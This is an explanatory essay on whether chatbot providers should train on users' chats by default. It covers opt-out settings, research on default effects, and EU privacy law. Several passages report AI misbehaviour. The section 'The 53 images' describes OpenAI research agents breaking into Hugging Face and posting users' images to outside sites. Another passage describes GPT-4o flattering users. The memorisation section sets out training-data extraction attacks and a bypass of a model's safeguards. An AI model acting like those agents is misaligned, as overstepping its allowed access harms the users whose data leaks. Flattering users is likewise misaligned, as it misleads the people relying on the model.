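OpenAI lets users refuse training in two places: a switch in the app and a "do not train on my content" request in its privacy portal. On 9 September 2026, the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that this made it seem as if OpenAI could train on people's data even after they had turned the switch off. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called Contente's description "flatly false" and said the two were "just two independent ways to opt-out". *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on the small blog The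 AI Downside, recorded the dispute and quoted OpenAI's documentation, which by then stated that "either option is sufficient".

Sottiaux was right about the policy, but Contente's confusion was understandable because OpenAI's help page in August had described both routes without mentioning that one was enough. "Sufficient" also needs qualification, since neither route changes the setting for Codex environments.

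The second complaint is harder to judge. On 9 and 10 September, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that they had turned training off and later found it on again. One wrote that they had "made a careful note" of when they turned it off. Another had turned it off only the week before, and a third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, several of them in the EU, wrote that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company took "painstaking care" over people's privacy, but did not explain the reports.

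These reports are decent evidence that some people found the switch on when they expected it to be off, but they can't establish the cause. A few of the users may have misremembered, or changed the setting in a different account. Others may have changed it while signed out, when OpenAI would have saved the choice only in their browser. A fault is also plausible, perhaps one that resets the setting when a subscription lapses or restarts. OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* states that the setting belongs to the account, not the device, so updating the app shouldn't affect it if it works as described.

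The reports also don't show how common the problem is, since people whose switch had never moved had less reason to post. EU users may have had no trouble because the law there is stricter, but a handful of comments is too few to show that. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI had moved the switches deliberately. None of the reports shows whether OpenAI trained on anything while the switch was on.

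The opt-out covers only new conversations, so if the training setting came back on for two weeks, even by accident, the chats from those weeks would apparently remain available for training after the user turned it off again. A dated record of changes to the setting, visible to the user, would settle most individual cases. Without one, users have to rely on memory or screenshots.

Asking a chatbot does not settle how large the risk is, because chatbots are unreliable about their own providers' practices, as Christakis acknowledges. On 23 February 2026 he asked all five how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak to other users. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out or replacing the name of a new concept with "Concept X". Their answers show only the kind of advice a worried user would get.

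### When a court overrides deletion

Privacy settings cannot stop a court from ordering a company to keep users' chats. In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* alleged that OpenAI's models reproduced its articles word for word. Its lawyers argued that ChatGPT's logs, including those that users had deleted, could contain examples. On 13 May 2025 Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, including temporary and deleted chats.

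VentureBeat (2025) reported that the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to API customers without zero data retention, a contractual arrangement under which OpenAI does not store prompts or replies after answering. The order exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans and API customers with zero data retention. It therefore covered some organisations as well as individuals. OpenAI promised small firms on the Team plan that it would not train on their data by default, but it still had to keep the chats they deleted.

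OpenAI complied at once but did not tell users until 5 June, more than three weeks later. Anyone who deleted a chat in the meantime had good reason to expect it to be gone within 30 days. OpenAI held the preserved data in a separate system, open to a few legal and security staff, and told users that the data would not automatically go to the *Times*. The company called the demand baseless and asked the court to withdraw the order. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang indicated that the order was temporary and told the two sides to work out how to test, on a sample, whether deleted chats differed from the rest.

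The obligation lasted about five months. On 9 October 2025 Wang filed a new order that, with some exceptions, freed OpenAI from having to preserve all such data from then on (Willison, 2025). Referring to users' chats, OpenAI told them that it had fought the demand and "restored your right to remove them". By then the dispute was about handing over conversations. According to OpenAI, the *Times* first asked for 1.4 billion of them, and later for 20 million.

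## Why do most users keep the default?

An opt-out protects only the people who use it, and to use it, the owner of the flour business has to know that ChatGPT's training setting exists, find it and decide to turn it off. As of December 2026, no large chatbot provider appears to have published the share of its users who opt out, so the belief that most users keep the default rests on research into other defaults, such as those for organ donation and cookie banners. That research supports the belief, but the size of the default's effect varies widely, and researchers still disagree about how much of it is real.

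### Effort, advice and loss

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pools earlier experiments and examines three causes of default effects, labelled ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the default takes no work, while changing it takes some. Endorsement means that people read the preset option as advice from whoever designed the choice. A switch that is already on and labeled "Improve the model for everyone" looks like a recommendation. Endorsement has less effect when people distrust the designer, so a user who is suspicious of OpenAI may be more willing to look for the switch.

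Endowment means that people treat the preset option as something they already have, and giving something up tends to feel worse than never having had it. Gemini users who opt out do lose something, because they can't keep their chat history. Li (2025) complained in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy* that the opt-out needlessly tied privacy to reduced functionality and that a more flexible control was hard to find. The first complaint fits the arrangement OpenAI dropped in April 2024 better than the current one.

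To see which cause matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each experiment was likely to trigger each cause. Default effects were larger in experiments that scored higher on endorsement or endowment, while ease made no measurable difference. The researchers warn against reading much into the surprising result for ease, because the experiments hardly varied the effort involved. Effort varies more in real systems. Chile, for example, once made people who wanted to refuse organ donation tick a box, then changed the rule to require a notarised statement. Turning off training in a chatbot is much easier than getting a statement notarised but harder than clicking the other button on the same page, so ease probably matters more for chatbots than these results suggest.

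### An experiment on consent, and its replication

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. Some saw an empty box marked "Notify me about more health surveys", and 48.2% ticked it. Others saw an empty box marked "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", and 96.3% left it empty, which counted as agreeing.

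The 48-point gap overstates the effect of the default, because the wording changed too. Two more groups saw the same boxes already ticked. Pre-ticking "Notify me" raised agreement from 48.2% to 73.8%, and pre-ticking "Do NOT notify me" lowered it from 96.3% to 69.2%. With the wording held constant, the default changed agreement by about 26 points.

A second experiment, with 235 people, used Yes and No buttons and added a forced choice, in which neither button was preset and participants had to answer to finish. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards that favors their hypothesis.

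| Share who agreed to further contact | "No contact" preset | Forced choice | "Contact" preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Johnson and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Notify me" | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% |

In the 2002 study, the default changed agreement by about 30 percentage points under either wording. In the replication, it raised agreement by less than five points under the positive wording and had a slight effect in the opposite direction under the negative one. Overall, 60.5% agreed when contact was preset and 61.1% when it wasn't. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that the original study had only about 39 people in each group, so chance could have inflated its result. They also suggest that attitudes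 to online surveys may have changed. People who do surveys for money presumably want to hear about more of them, and a default has little effect when people already know what they want. The low figures in the bottom row probably include people who misread the double negative.

The same team had more success replicating a 2003 experiment in which people imagined moving to a new state and choosing whether to be an organ donor. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that in the original experiment, 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when refusal was the default, and 79% when they had to choose. In the replication, the figures were 73.5%, 62.5% and 69.7%. The default still had an effect, but the gap between the two default conditions was 11 points instead of 40.

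*Reconsidering Privacy Choices* comes closer to a decision about private data than the studies of imaginary organ donation and survey invitations do. Participants decided whether to "log in", which would link their sensitive disclosures to their personal information. Fewer people logged in when they had to make an active choice, or when the default protected them, than when the default was to share. The researchers had expected repeated exposure to make people less susceptible to defaults, but the effect grew. It may therefore be optimistic to expect daily chatbot users to get round to the settings eventually.

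### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled results from 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The average effect of defaults was 0.68 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments with different outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, this was about 27 percentage points, almost the same as the effect of the default alone in the first 2002 experiment.

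The effect of defaults varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Chance differences between samples explained almost none of this variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental decisions, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment, though the researchers call that speculation.

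Publication bias could make the average too high if studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the small studies scattered evenly around the average. They estimated that eight studies were missing and, unexpectedly, that these had larger effects, so adding them raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

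Nudges are techniques that change how a choice is presented without removing any options, and defaults are one kind. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a stricter correction, using a set of models that estimate how likely weak results are to go unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence on that group undecided.

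Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) objects that this correction assumes the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero can fit them only if many negative results went unpublished. But the same published results could appear with few studies missing if most nudges do almost nothing and a few have large effects, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which is true. By the article's calculation, even Maier and colleagues' model implies an average effect of 0.26 among the nudges that work in the intended direction. That figure proves little by itself, because an average that leaves out the failures has to be positive. The point about variation is sound, though, and Maier and colleagues allow that some nudges may work.

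Defaults look like one of the stronger nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their effect separately at 0.58, but from only 14 results, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. For a choice in which people can see both options, 27 points is probably a high forecast. Chatbot settings differ because many users never see the options.

### Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

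Cookie banners present a privacy choice to people who are trying to do something else. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. In one of their three experiments, some visitors saw a list of purposes for cookies with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with every box empty. Fewer than 0.1% of the visitors who saw empty boxes allowed cookies for every purpose.

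That number counts everyone who loaded the page, and about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. Most of them probably ignored the banner rather than rejecting its contents. The banner's position had a large effect for the same reason. A box in the bottom-left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, while a bar across the top got one from only 2.9%. A training switch inside a settings menu is less visible than either.

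In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) avoided the problem of fleeting visitors by following people across the web. They recruited 563 Americans to install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners, in six randomly assigned designs, and passed each choice on to the website when it could. During ordinary browsing, people shown a neutral banner accepted all cookies 61% of the time, rejected them 14% of the time, and closed the banner without choosing 22% of the time.

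Hiding an option behind one extra click had by far the strongest effect. Rejections fell by about two-thirds when users had to go to the settings to reject, and acceptances fell by about 70% when they had to go there to accept. Colours and button order changed the figures by only a few points. ChatGPT's training switch takes more than one click to reach, and users aren't prompted to look for it during an ordinary chat.

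Farronato and colleagues also asked people what they thought closing the banner did, and 52.2% believed it rejected cookies. On most American websites, closing the banner accepts them. So a company cannot safely treat inaction as agreement. Still, most people accepted cookies on a neutral banner, and some chatbot users would surely agree to training if asked. The participants had let researchers put an extension in their browser, so they may be less concerned about privacy than most people.

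In a much larger example, Apple has required iPhone apps since April 2021 to ask users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe the change as a shift from opt-out to opt-in, but for anyone who sees the prompt, it works more like a forced choice.

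According to PPC Land's *Adjust's 2026 mobile app report*, between 11% and 15% of people opted in at first. Adjust, which measures mobile advertising, later found rates of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*, and 38% by early 2026. AppsFlyer, which also measures app advertising, found higher rates in 2025, at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK.

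Adjust's 38% leaves out people who have set their phones to block all such requests, so the share of all iPhone owners who agree must be lower. Both firms also earn their money from advertising data, so they have reason to present agreement as common. Somewhat under half of people accept tracking when Apple's prompt asks them outright, while about three-fifths accept cookies on a banner. Farronato and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Apple's wording, which discourages sharing. They also suspect that people find some phone data, such as location, more sensitive. Even when a forced choice removes the default, whoever writes the question can still influence the answer.

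### What chatbot users know

Christakis says there is little direct evidence about chatbots. He cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 Americans, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

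These surveys show that people confide in chatbots without knowing much about what happens to their conversations, and that many object when told. They don't show whether people know that a training setting exists. No published study appears to have measured how many chatbot users have found the setting, how many have changed it, or how many who left it alone did so on purpose. Providers could use their own records to count how many have changed it.

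Evidence from other contexts is a fair guide to the direction of the default effect but a poor guide to its size. Users may be more likely to keep a chatbot's default than the defaults in the experiments, because the setting is out of sight, it covers every future chat, and they have no occasion to think about it. But someone who spends hours a week with a chatbot has more reason to care about the setting than a shopper passing through a website, and news coverage such as the reports on Project Lily may send many users to their settings.

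### One million users

Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot has one million users and 5% of them ever change the training setting, always to match what they want. Under an opt-out default, 50,000 people refuse and the provider may train on the chats of the other 950,000. Under an opt-in default, 50,000 people agree and the provider may train only on their chats. The provider may therefore train on the chats of 900,000 more people under the opt-out default, even though users' opinions are the same in both cases.

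When users have to choose, the result depends on what they want and how the provider asks. The share who agree would be 38% if they responded as iPhone users do to Apple's prompt, and 61% if they responded as Farronato and colleagues' participants did to a neutral cookie banner.

| Rule | Users included in training | Users with the wrong outcome if 38% are willing | Users with the wrong outcome if 61% are willing |
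|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out default | 950,000 | 570,000 unwilling users included | 340,000 unwilling users included |
| Opt-in default | 50,000 | 330,000 willing users left out | 560,000 willing users left out |
| Forced choice | 380,000 or 610,000 | None, if everyone understands the question | None, if everyone understands the question |

Under either default, the same number of users are included whether 38% or 61% are willing. If a provider reported a 5% opt-out rate, readers would therefore learn very little about what its users want. The rate would mostly measure how many of them knew about the setting and cared enough to change it.

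A screen that everyone must answer, but with the switch already on, as Anthropic's was, falls in between. If 300,000 of a million users pressed the main button without noticing the switch, and 38% of the rest agreed, 566,000 would be included, compared with 380,000 on a neutral screen.

### PostHog explains its default

Companies rarely say why they chose a default. PostHog, which sells software that shows businesses how people use their websites and apps, did so in 2026, when it decided to train its own models on data its customers store with it. In *Training our own AI models*, it wrote that customers on its American servers would be included unless they opted out. Customers on its European servers, and those whose contracts ruled out training, would be excluded by default. PostHog promised to anonymise the data first and not to send or sell it to outside model providers.

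Under the heading "Why this is opt out, not opt in", PostHog explained with unusual frankness that it would otherwise "not have enough data to train a model that's actually useful". This reason makes sense only if PostHog expected many customers to keep whichever default it set. It did not say how much data it needed or how many customers it thought would opt in.

PostHog emailed every customer about the change, put notices in the product and delayed training until 29 June. But only an administrator can turn the setting off, and customers who do so can't use the new features that depend on the models. The setting also belongs to the business that pays PostHog, so the people whose clicks and page visits make up much of the data can't turn it off themselves.

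PostHog's argument is harder to make for the largest chatbots. If only 5% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users agreed to training, OpenAI would still have the chats of about 45 million people. Those people might not be typical, and a model trained on their chats might serve other users less well, but that is a different problem from having too little data.

PostHog's European customers can opt in to AI training unless their contracts forbid it, while its American customers can opt out. The company will therefore have opt-in and opt-out rates for the same product and the same kind of training. Customers in the two regions differ in other ways, so comparing the rates would not isolate the effect of the default, but it would be more direct evidence about defaults for AI training than any chatbot provider has published.

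## Should providers have to ask before training on prompts?

If most people keep the default setting, the provider that chooses it also decides whether most people's chats are used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic have made parts of the case for an opt-out default in their help pages and announcements. The full case is that real conversations make models better and safer, that a model trained only on volunteers' chats would serve other people worse, that each person runs little risk, and that somebody has to pay for a service most people use for free.

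People who want providers to ask first reply that not opting out doesn't amount to consent and that chats are unusually revealing. They add that a provider cannot easily undo what a model has learned, and that business customers already get by default the protection that individuals have to seek out.

### What real conversations add

OpenAI says that users' data helps it "better understand user needs and preferences". Anthropic expects the data to improve its models' coding and reasoning and to reduce the number of harmless chats flagged by mistake. These expectations are sensible, but neither company appears to have tested them publicly by comparing a model trained on users' chats with the same model trained without them.

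The published gains are older or narrower. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI took prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, its web page for trying out models, and hired contractors to write and rank answers. Judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The improvement can't be credited to customers' prompts alone, because training also relied on the contractors' answers and rankings, and on some prompts the contractors wrote themselves.

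The last stage of training in that experiment used about 31,000 customer prompts, with no more than 200 from any one customer, and the Playground repeatedly notified people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI therefore made a major improvement in chatbots with prompts from a fairly small number of people whom it had told.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported a clearer result in September 2025. Its software suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. But accepting a line of code is a much clearer signal than anything in a chat about a divorce, so a general chatbot may gain less from training on its users' chats.

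Users' data can also make a model worse. People like agreement, so a model trained on their ratings learns to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything. The company later explained that one of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

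Providers also have other sources of training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists datasets from partners, material from human trainers and, increasingly, synthetic data, which is prompts and examples generated by a model. But a contractor or model asked to invent a baker's question about flour will probably write a tidy one, while real users are vague, change their minds and paste in the wrong document. Real conversations therefore probably help, but nobody outside the companies can estimate how much, and 31,000 prompts from 2022 are weak evidence of how many a much stronger model needs.

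The safety argument is better for abuse classifiers. People who use a chatbot to write scams will not volunteer their chats, so a classifier trained only on volunteers' data would have few examples of the abuse it is meant to catch. That supports training abuse classifiers on flagged chats without asking, which Anthropic already allows itself to do, but not training the chatbot itself on everyone's chats.

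### Would volunteers be enough?

Users who agree to training may differ from those who don't in ways that matter. Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer, because some hospitals ask patients before releasing their records for research. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies of it. Patients who agreed often differed from those who did not in age, income, health or other respects, but not in a consistent direction, so researchers couldn't easily correct for the differences in advance.

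If providers had to ask first, the users who agreed might be younger, more technical or less worried about their health than others, and a model trained on their chats might be worse at answering someone frightened about a lump. This is plausible but seems untested. But an opt-out default also produces a selected group. It leaves out the people who care most about privacy and nearly all business customers, whose lawyers, accountants and engineers ask the kind of questions that providers most want to answer well. If leaving out a whole class of users ruined a model, the damage should appear first in its answers to those customers, yet OpenAI still sells to them.

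Even a 5% opt-in rate would bring OpenAI tens of millions of volunteers, so it could give more weight in training to languages and topics that are underrepresented in their prompts. But weighting can't make up for questions that no volunteer asks.

### Who pays for a free chatbot?

Individuals who pay for a chatbot get the same training default as free users, which makes it hard to defend the default by saying that free users pay for an expensive service with their chats. Providers can also cover the cost of free users in other ways, such as advertisements, which OpenAI now shows to many of them.

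Google has made the exchange more explicit for developers. Under its 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google could use prompts sent through the free tier to improve its products, but not those sent through the paid tier. Developers could see the price of keeping their prompts from being used this way and decide whether to pay it. If consumer chatbots worked the same way, the argument from payment would be much stronger, though only people who could afford the paid tier would get this privacy.

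### Silence, and which mistake is worse

A person who has never heard of the training setting has not agreed to training by leaving it on. Defenders of opt-out defaults can fairly answer that nobody agrees individually to most of what companies do with data, such as counting which buttons people press, and that asking about everything would be intolerable. Silence under an opt-in default is no better as evidence of refusal, since some people who never saw the question would have agreed. The choice of default therefore depends on how bad it is to train on the prompts of people who would have refused, compared with leaving out the prompts of people who would have agreed.

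The earlier illustration of a million users, 5% of whom ever change the setting, allows a rough calculation. If 61% are willing to have their prompts used for training, an opt-out default wrongly includes 340,000 people, while an opt-in default wrongly leaves out 560,000. Opt-out makes fewer mistakes, but opt-in is better if wrongly including a person is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly leaving one out (560,000 divided by 340,000). If only 38% are willing, the figures are 570,000 and 330,000, and opt-in is better unless wrongly including a person is less than about 0.6 times as bad as wrongly leaving one out.

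Training on an unwilling person's chats seems clearly worse than leaving out a willing person's. A willing person whom the provider leaves out still gets to use the improved model, and the provider can ask again next month. But an unwilling person's chats may end up in a finished model, and the remedies for that are poor. The difference comes mostly from the difficulty of undoing training, so an easy, reliable way to remove one person's chats from a model would considerably weaken the case for opt-in.

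It also matters how much people reveal in chats. Somebody searching for a lawyer types a few words, while somebody asking a chatbot about a dismissal may paste in the letter, name the manager and describe the events behind it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined real conversations and found personally identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, tasks that users might not think of as personal. It also found sexual preferences and drug habits in chats that contained no identifying details, so a filter for such details would miss them.

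The opposing evidence is that most chats are mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages and put only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. But people were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is nearly 48 million a day. Search histories can also reveal a lot over several years, and search companies have long used them to improve their products without asking. The comparison is limited, because a search engine that learns which results people click does not write new text from what it has learned.

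The last argument for asking first is that providers already do so for organisations. Companies' duty of confidentiality to their clients partly explains why they are treated differently, but individuals handle other people's secrets too. The business rule shows that a provider can run a successful service on an opt-in default. But providers may be able to offer businesses that default only because they train on consumers' chats, so it doesn't show that they could do without those chats too.

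### Can a model repeat someone's chat?

OpenAI calls it a rare failure when a model repeats its training text. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* adds that this is more likely for text that appears often in the training data, such as a passage that many websites quote. If so, an ordinary person's chat should be among the text least likely to be repeated.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). The model eventually stopped repeating the word, and some of what it wrote next was text from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers.

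The researchers confirmed that ChatGPT had memorized a passage by finding it in a very large collection of web text. Private chats aren't on the web, so if ChatGPT had repeated part of one, the researchers would have had nothing to match it with. The absence of chats from their results therefore isn't evidence that the model had memorized none.

Defences against that attack improved, but extraction is still possible. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) tested four commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4%. Harry Potter must be one of the most copied texts on the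 internet, so these results fit OpenAI's account quite well. They also show that the amount of text that can be extracted depends heavily on the company.

Less common text can also be extracted from a model. When Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they recovered an 87-character string that occurred in only one document, where it appeared ten times. A pricing formula that its owner repeats through a long negotiation would appear in the training data in a rather similar way.

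User conversations would mostly enter a model in the later stages of training. The most relevant experiment on those stages used open models, whose training data researchers can inspect. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues gave a model little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then generated a question, and many of these questions closely resembled ones from its training. Data from reinforcement learning also leaked this way, although John Schulman had considered that unlikely. Checking for matching strings, the usual method, missed at least nine-tenths of what leaked because the model often reworded it.

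None of these experiments recovered a consumer's chat from a commercial chatbot, and the risk to any one person from this route is probably very small. But providers expose a great many people to it at once. A hypothetical one-in-a-million chance per person would still mean about 900 people among ChatGPT's users.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a different kind of leak, in which users' files got out without anyone having to extract them from a model. The disclosure was a new entry on *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that reports on OpenAI's review of its own AI agents. Agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The review began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

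The entry said that agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which closely paraphrases the entry, adds that the vast majority of this data did not come from users. But OpenAI had so far found 53 instances in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the address to open one. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this "not an appropriate use of this data".

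The images came from accounts whose settings allowed training. Before using such data, OpenAI removes the account details and runs a version of Privacy Filter, its masking tool. It said it could not link the images back to the accounts. De-identification is meant to prevent such links, but this also means OpenAI presumably couldn't warn the people whose images its agents had posted. Removing a name also does little to anonymise a photograph of someone's face. Three people with knowledge of OpenAI's methods told Reuters, which Constantin cites, that personal information can survive anonymisation.

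OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images. It also declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it was unclear whether 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, possibly with several images each. By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had removed most of the images with the hosting companies' help and was still working on the rest.

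News organisations described the users' permission in different ways. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, the users "had authorised" the use of their data. The Brussels Times wrote that they had agreed to it, while Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, wrote that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is the accurate one, because some of these users may have wanted to help, but others may never have seen the opt-out switch.

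The default also affected whose images were at risk. A photograph that an employee uploaded through a firm's account would not normally have been in that dataset. An opt-in rule for consumers would not have stopped the agents, and volunteers' images could still have leaked. But there would probably have been fewer images to leak, and their owners would have chosen to take at least some risk.

Fifty-three cases among more than 900 million users would be decent evidence for the "small risk" premise if the count were final, but OpenAI is still working backwards through its agents' activity month by month and expects this to take months more. The company says the leaks happened before it strengthened its research environment, where it has since added monitoring and tests for data leaving its systems. These measures may well work, but a user deciding in the spring of 2026 whether to leave training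 on could not have known that research agents with internet access would handle the uploads, and could not have quantified the risk.

### Between the two defaults

Providers have several options besides an opt-in or opt-out default, such as keeping sensitive subjects out of training. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions, and promised not to train its main models on the conversations there. It also said it would keep advertisements away from chats about health and politics, so it evidently has some way to recognise these subjects elsewhere in ChatGPT.

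No classifier will catch every personal message. One that missed one in twenty of the 48 million sent each day would let through about 2.4 million. The findings on translation show how easily this could happen, because a request to translate a letter looks like a language task whatever the letter contains. A topic filter wouldn't protect the flour merchant either, since nobody would list flour prices as a sensitive subject. Excluding sensitive topics is worth doing under any default, but it can't replace giving users a choice.

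Providers could also offer users something in return for their data, and researchers have shown that this can work at a fair scale. WildChat, released by Zhao, Ren and colleagues in 2024, collected more than a million real conversations from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. In 2025 OpenAI gave some developers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models if they shared their traffic.

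Offering users something in return for their data makes the exchange visible, but it appeals most to people who can't otherwise afford the service, and some will paste in rubbish to earn the reward. Users would also be rewarded for other people's data. The owner of the flour business can agree to trade the pricing formula, but the customer's directors, who are named in the same contract, have not agreed and get nothing. Even people who know their chats will be collected type in a great deal that is private, as the study of identifying details found in WildChat, whose users knew that researchers would collect their chats.

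A provider could also ask separately about each purpose. OpenAI already does something like this for organisations that share their API data. They can make separate choices for feedback, test and fine-tuning data, and ordinary prompts and replies, and can set different rules for different projects. An individual gets one switch for training, which also covers contractors reading the chats. Separate questions would let someone accept training but refuse human readers. They would also add more screens, and people who face many questions tend to answer them carelessly, so it seems sensible to split only the purposes that people are likely to feel differently about, most clearly training and human review.

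The simplest change is to ask users a question with no preset answer and make "yes" and "no" equally easy to choose. Anthropic's 2025 screen came close, because users could keep using Claude whichever answer they gave. If its switch had not been preset and its two buttons had been the same size, far fewer people could have agreed by accident. Users might still misunderstand the question, and the company would still write it. The difference between Apple's prompt and a neutral cookie banner suggests that the wording could shift the result by about twenty points. A single answer also becomes outdated when the provider changes how it uses prompts.

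An extra screen at sign-up is easy for a provider to add, so the serious objection to it is that too many people would refuse. According to Adjust, 38% of people who see Apple's app-tracking prompt agree to it, even though its wording discourages agreement. The same share of ChatGPT's users would be more than 340 million people.

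## What does the law require of defaults and privacy promises?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans companies from training on what people type into chatbots. In the EU, a provider needs a legal ground for using personal data, and the ground it chooses largely determines whether it must ask users first. In the US, a provider can mostly choose its own default, but regulators can act against it if it breaks its privacy promises.

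### Consent and legitimate interest

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. That includes the directors' names in the flour contract. It probably doesn't include the pricing formula, which describes how to charge for flour, so European privacy law gives the least protection to the part the owner most wants to keep secret.

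The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and two of them could plausibly cover training on chats. One is consent, which a person has to give freely and through a clear action. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this basis against Planet49, whose lottery website had a pre-ticked cookie box. A provider that relies on consent therefore needs an opt-in default.

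The other ground is legitimate interest. A company can use personal data without asking if it has a good reason to, needs the data for that purpose, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that this works as an opt-out in practice, because the company can use the data of everyone who doesn't object. The GDPR does not rank its grounds, so it doesn't prefer opt-in to opt-out.

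Whether The Decoder is right that Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was unlawful in Europe depends on which legal basis Anthropic relied on. If it relied on consent, its preset switch looks a lot like the pre-ticked box in Planet49, and the claim is probably right. If it relied on legitimate interest, the pop-up was a notice with a way to object. Even a provider that asked every user for consent would need another legal basis for the people its users write about, such as the customer's directors.

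### The three-step test applied to a chat

National privacy regulators in Europe coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the board issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, which sets out a three-step test for judging an AI developer's claim of legitimate interest. The developer has to pass all three steps.

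The company first names an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example, so chatbot providers should meet this requirement easily.

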